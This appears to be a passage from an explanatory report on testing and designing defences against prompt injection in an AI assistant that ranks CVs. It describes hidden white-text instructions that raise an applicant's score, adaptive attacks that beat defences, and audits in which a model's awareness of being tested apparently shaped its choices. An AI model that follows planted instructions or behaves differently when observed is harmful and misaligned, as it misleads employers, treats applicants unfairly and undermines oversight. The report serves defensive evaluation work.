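The same method shows that the vendor's earlier tests were too small. The vendor planted 50 instructions in white type and none succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the true success rate. One of the 50 visible instructions succeeded, which gives an upper bound of about 9%. Both results met the vendor's limit of one in 50, but neither established that the true rate was below 2%. Establishing that would take about 150 trials with no successes.

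More trials won't help if they don't represent the attacks the assistant will face. The upper bound is valid only if the 300 instructions are a random sample of those attacks. The vendor could approximate such a sample for ordinary cheating by collecting hidden text from real CVs, with suitable data protection. It can't sample attacks that nobody has invented yet, and an adaptive attacker will choose something outside the sample.

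*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's Claude Code in which no attack succeeded in 720 runs. A researcher's targeted attack later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample, although the rule of three would have put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.4%. The 720 runs repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so they covered far fewer attacks than the total suggests. Even 720 different scenarios might have missed the researcher's method.

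A test in which every attack fails can still provide some evidence of resistance. Willison (2026) reports that people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and never got it to reveal a secret. He thinks developers' training has made such attacks much harder. Thousands of failures by people who were trying to succeed are better evidence than thousands of repetitions of an old attack. But these failures concern one assistant and one goal, and the number of emails doesn't measure the senders' skill.

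The model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. Those audits weren't injection tests, and the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse. Still, the CV vendor should avoid giving test CVs names like "Test Candidate 14" and should mix those CVs with ordinary applications.

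### Designs that limit a fooled model

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were all designed to prevent or detect manipulation. Other designs are based on the same assumption as OWASP's guidance, that some attacks will succeed, and use ordinary software to limit what those attacks can do. The best-known example is CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

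Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to a colleague whose address is in an email. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the address, fetch the notes, send them.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each piece of data came from.
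4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks a security policy, such as a rule that confidential notes may go only to people who already have access to them.

An instruction in the email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. It could make the second model return the attacker's address, but the interpreter would have recorded that the address came from an untrusted source and could block the message. This protection depends on a correct policy and an interpreter without serious bugs, but not on how the attacker words the instruction.

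CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without them. The seven-point difference is the loss in usefulness, and the 23% of tasks it didn't complete were not successful attacks. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. Users may also be interrupted when a policy needs their approval.

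Later designs have extended the idea. Fides, from Microsoft researchers, labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and hides untrusted data from the model that plans the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies a similar separation to agents that operate a screen, which is harder because an agent normally looks at the screen before choosing each step. Its design has the model write a complete plan in advance, with alternatives for what it might find. This kept up to 57% of leading models' performance on a benchmark of computer tasks, so the loss was much larger than CaMeL's seven points.

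An attacker could still change what appeared on the screen to make the agent choose the wrong option from those its designers had allowed in the approved plan.

### Would such a design protect the CV ranking?

CaMeL would prevent several kinds of harm in a CV assistant. If the recruiter asked only for a ranking, a line in a CV couldn't make the assistant send an email or open a website. An authority could check this by reading the program and its permissions, without relying on a success rate.

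The white line could still raise the score of the applicant who wrote it. The program would use the second model to score the CV, and the model would follow the line and return 98 instead of 40. The program would then sort the applicants as intended, but with a wrong score. The interpreter would label that score as coming from an untrusted CV, but every other score would have the same label, so a policy that blocked such scores would block the whole ranking.

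Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't aim to stop an attack that changes only the text a model produces, such as a false summary of an email. That may be a minor harm for an email agent compared with stolen files, but for a CV assistant, a false assessment is the harm that a defence needs to prevent.

The vendor's redesigned assistant has the same limit, because the model that fills in the form can still enter false information. That may be how one visible instruction got through in the second round of tests.

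The vendor could limit the damage by capping the points that depend on the model's reading. Suppose ordinary software checked qualifications and employment dates against outside records, and the model's reading of the remaining fields could contribute at most 15 points out of 100. A planted instruction could then add no more than 15 points, however cleverly the applicant wrote it. That limit is guaranteed, but 15 points might still be enough to reach the shortlist. This design would also make the assistant more expensive to run and worse at recognising unusual talent.

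A design of this kind leaves the vendor with less to test. The vendor no longer needs thousands of attempts to find out whether a CV can make the assistant send email, and can concentrate on whether a CV can change its own score. Success rates remain the main evidence for that question.

### What an assessor would need in the test report

A vendor can settle part of the dispute about success rates by reporting one rate for common tricks and another for a skilled attacker. Suppose common tricks from real CVs succeed in none of 300 trials, but a specialist who can see the scores gets 30 of 50 instructions through after two days' work. The employer can use the first rate to judge what to expect from most applicants today, and the second to judge what could happen once a working trick spreads online. Because of that second risk, the vendor also needs a way to detect and block a new trick quickly.

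The draft standard prEN 18282 has clauses on testing and acceptance criteria. Whatever the final text requires, an assessor would need the following details.

| Detail | What the vendor should record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker knowledge | What the testers knew about the prompts, filters and scoring rules, and whether they could see scores | Full knowledge raised the success rate against MELON from 76% to 95% |
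| Attempts | The number of different instructions, the repetitions of each, and the definition of an attempt and a success | Ten runs of one instruction aren't ten different attacks |
| System version | The exact text extractor, models, prompts and scoring form | A change to any of them could alter the result |
| Tools and safeguards | What was switched on during the test and what customers use by default | Safeguards cut one Claude success rate from 78.6% to 57.1% |
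| Results | Successes for each method of delivery, with upper bounds, and accuracy on ordinary CVs | An average can hide a method that usually works |
| Retest triggers | The changes, discoveries and dates that require another test | An old result may not apply to the product on sale |

The vendor should also record how much effort an attack took. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model. Under identical conditions, two of four leading models were jailbroken for less than $300 each, while the other two withstood the attacks. For a CV assistant, hours may be a better measure than dollars, since an attack that takes a specialist three weeks poses a different risk from one that an applicant can work out in an evening.

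People outside the team that built the defence should write at least some of the attacks. They should know how the defence works, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, because secrecy may not last. The assessor also needs a record of the failed attempts, since a list of successes doesn't show how hard the testers tried. Where the result is a change in score, ordinary software can measure it, which avoids relying on another language model as the judge. Nasr and colleagues found that such a judge could be fooled.

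The vendor should retest whenever the product changes or someone publishes a new attack. It also needs a fixed date for the next test, because it may not hear about every new attack.

A vendor that moved to each new model version would need a new injection test about every ten weeks. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The vendor could test less often by staying on one version, provided that its supplier agreed to keep that version available and the vendor kept checking it against new attacks.
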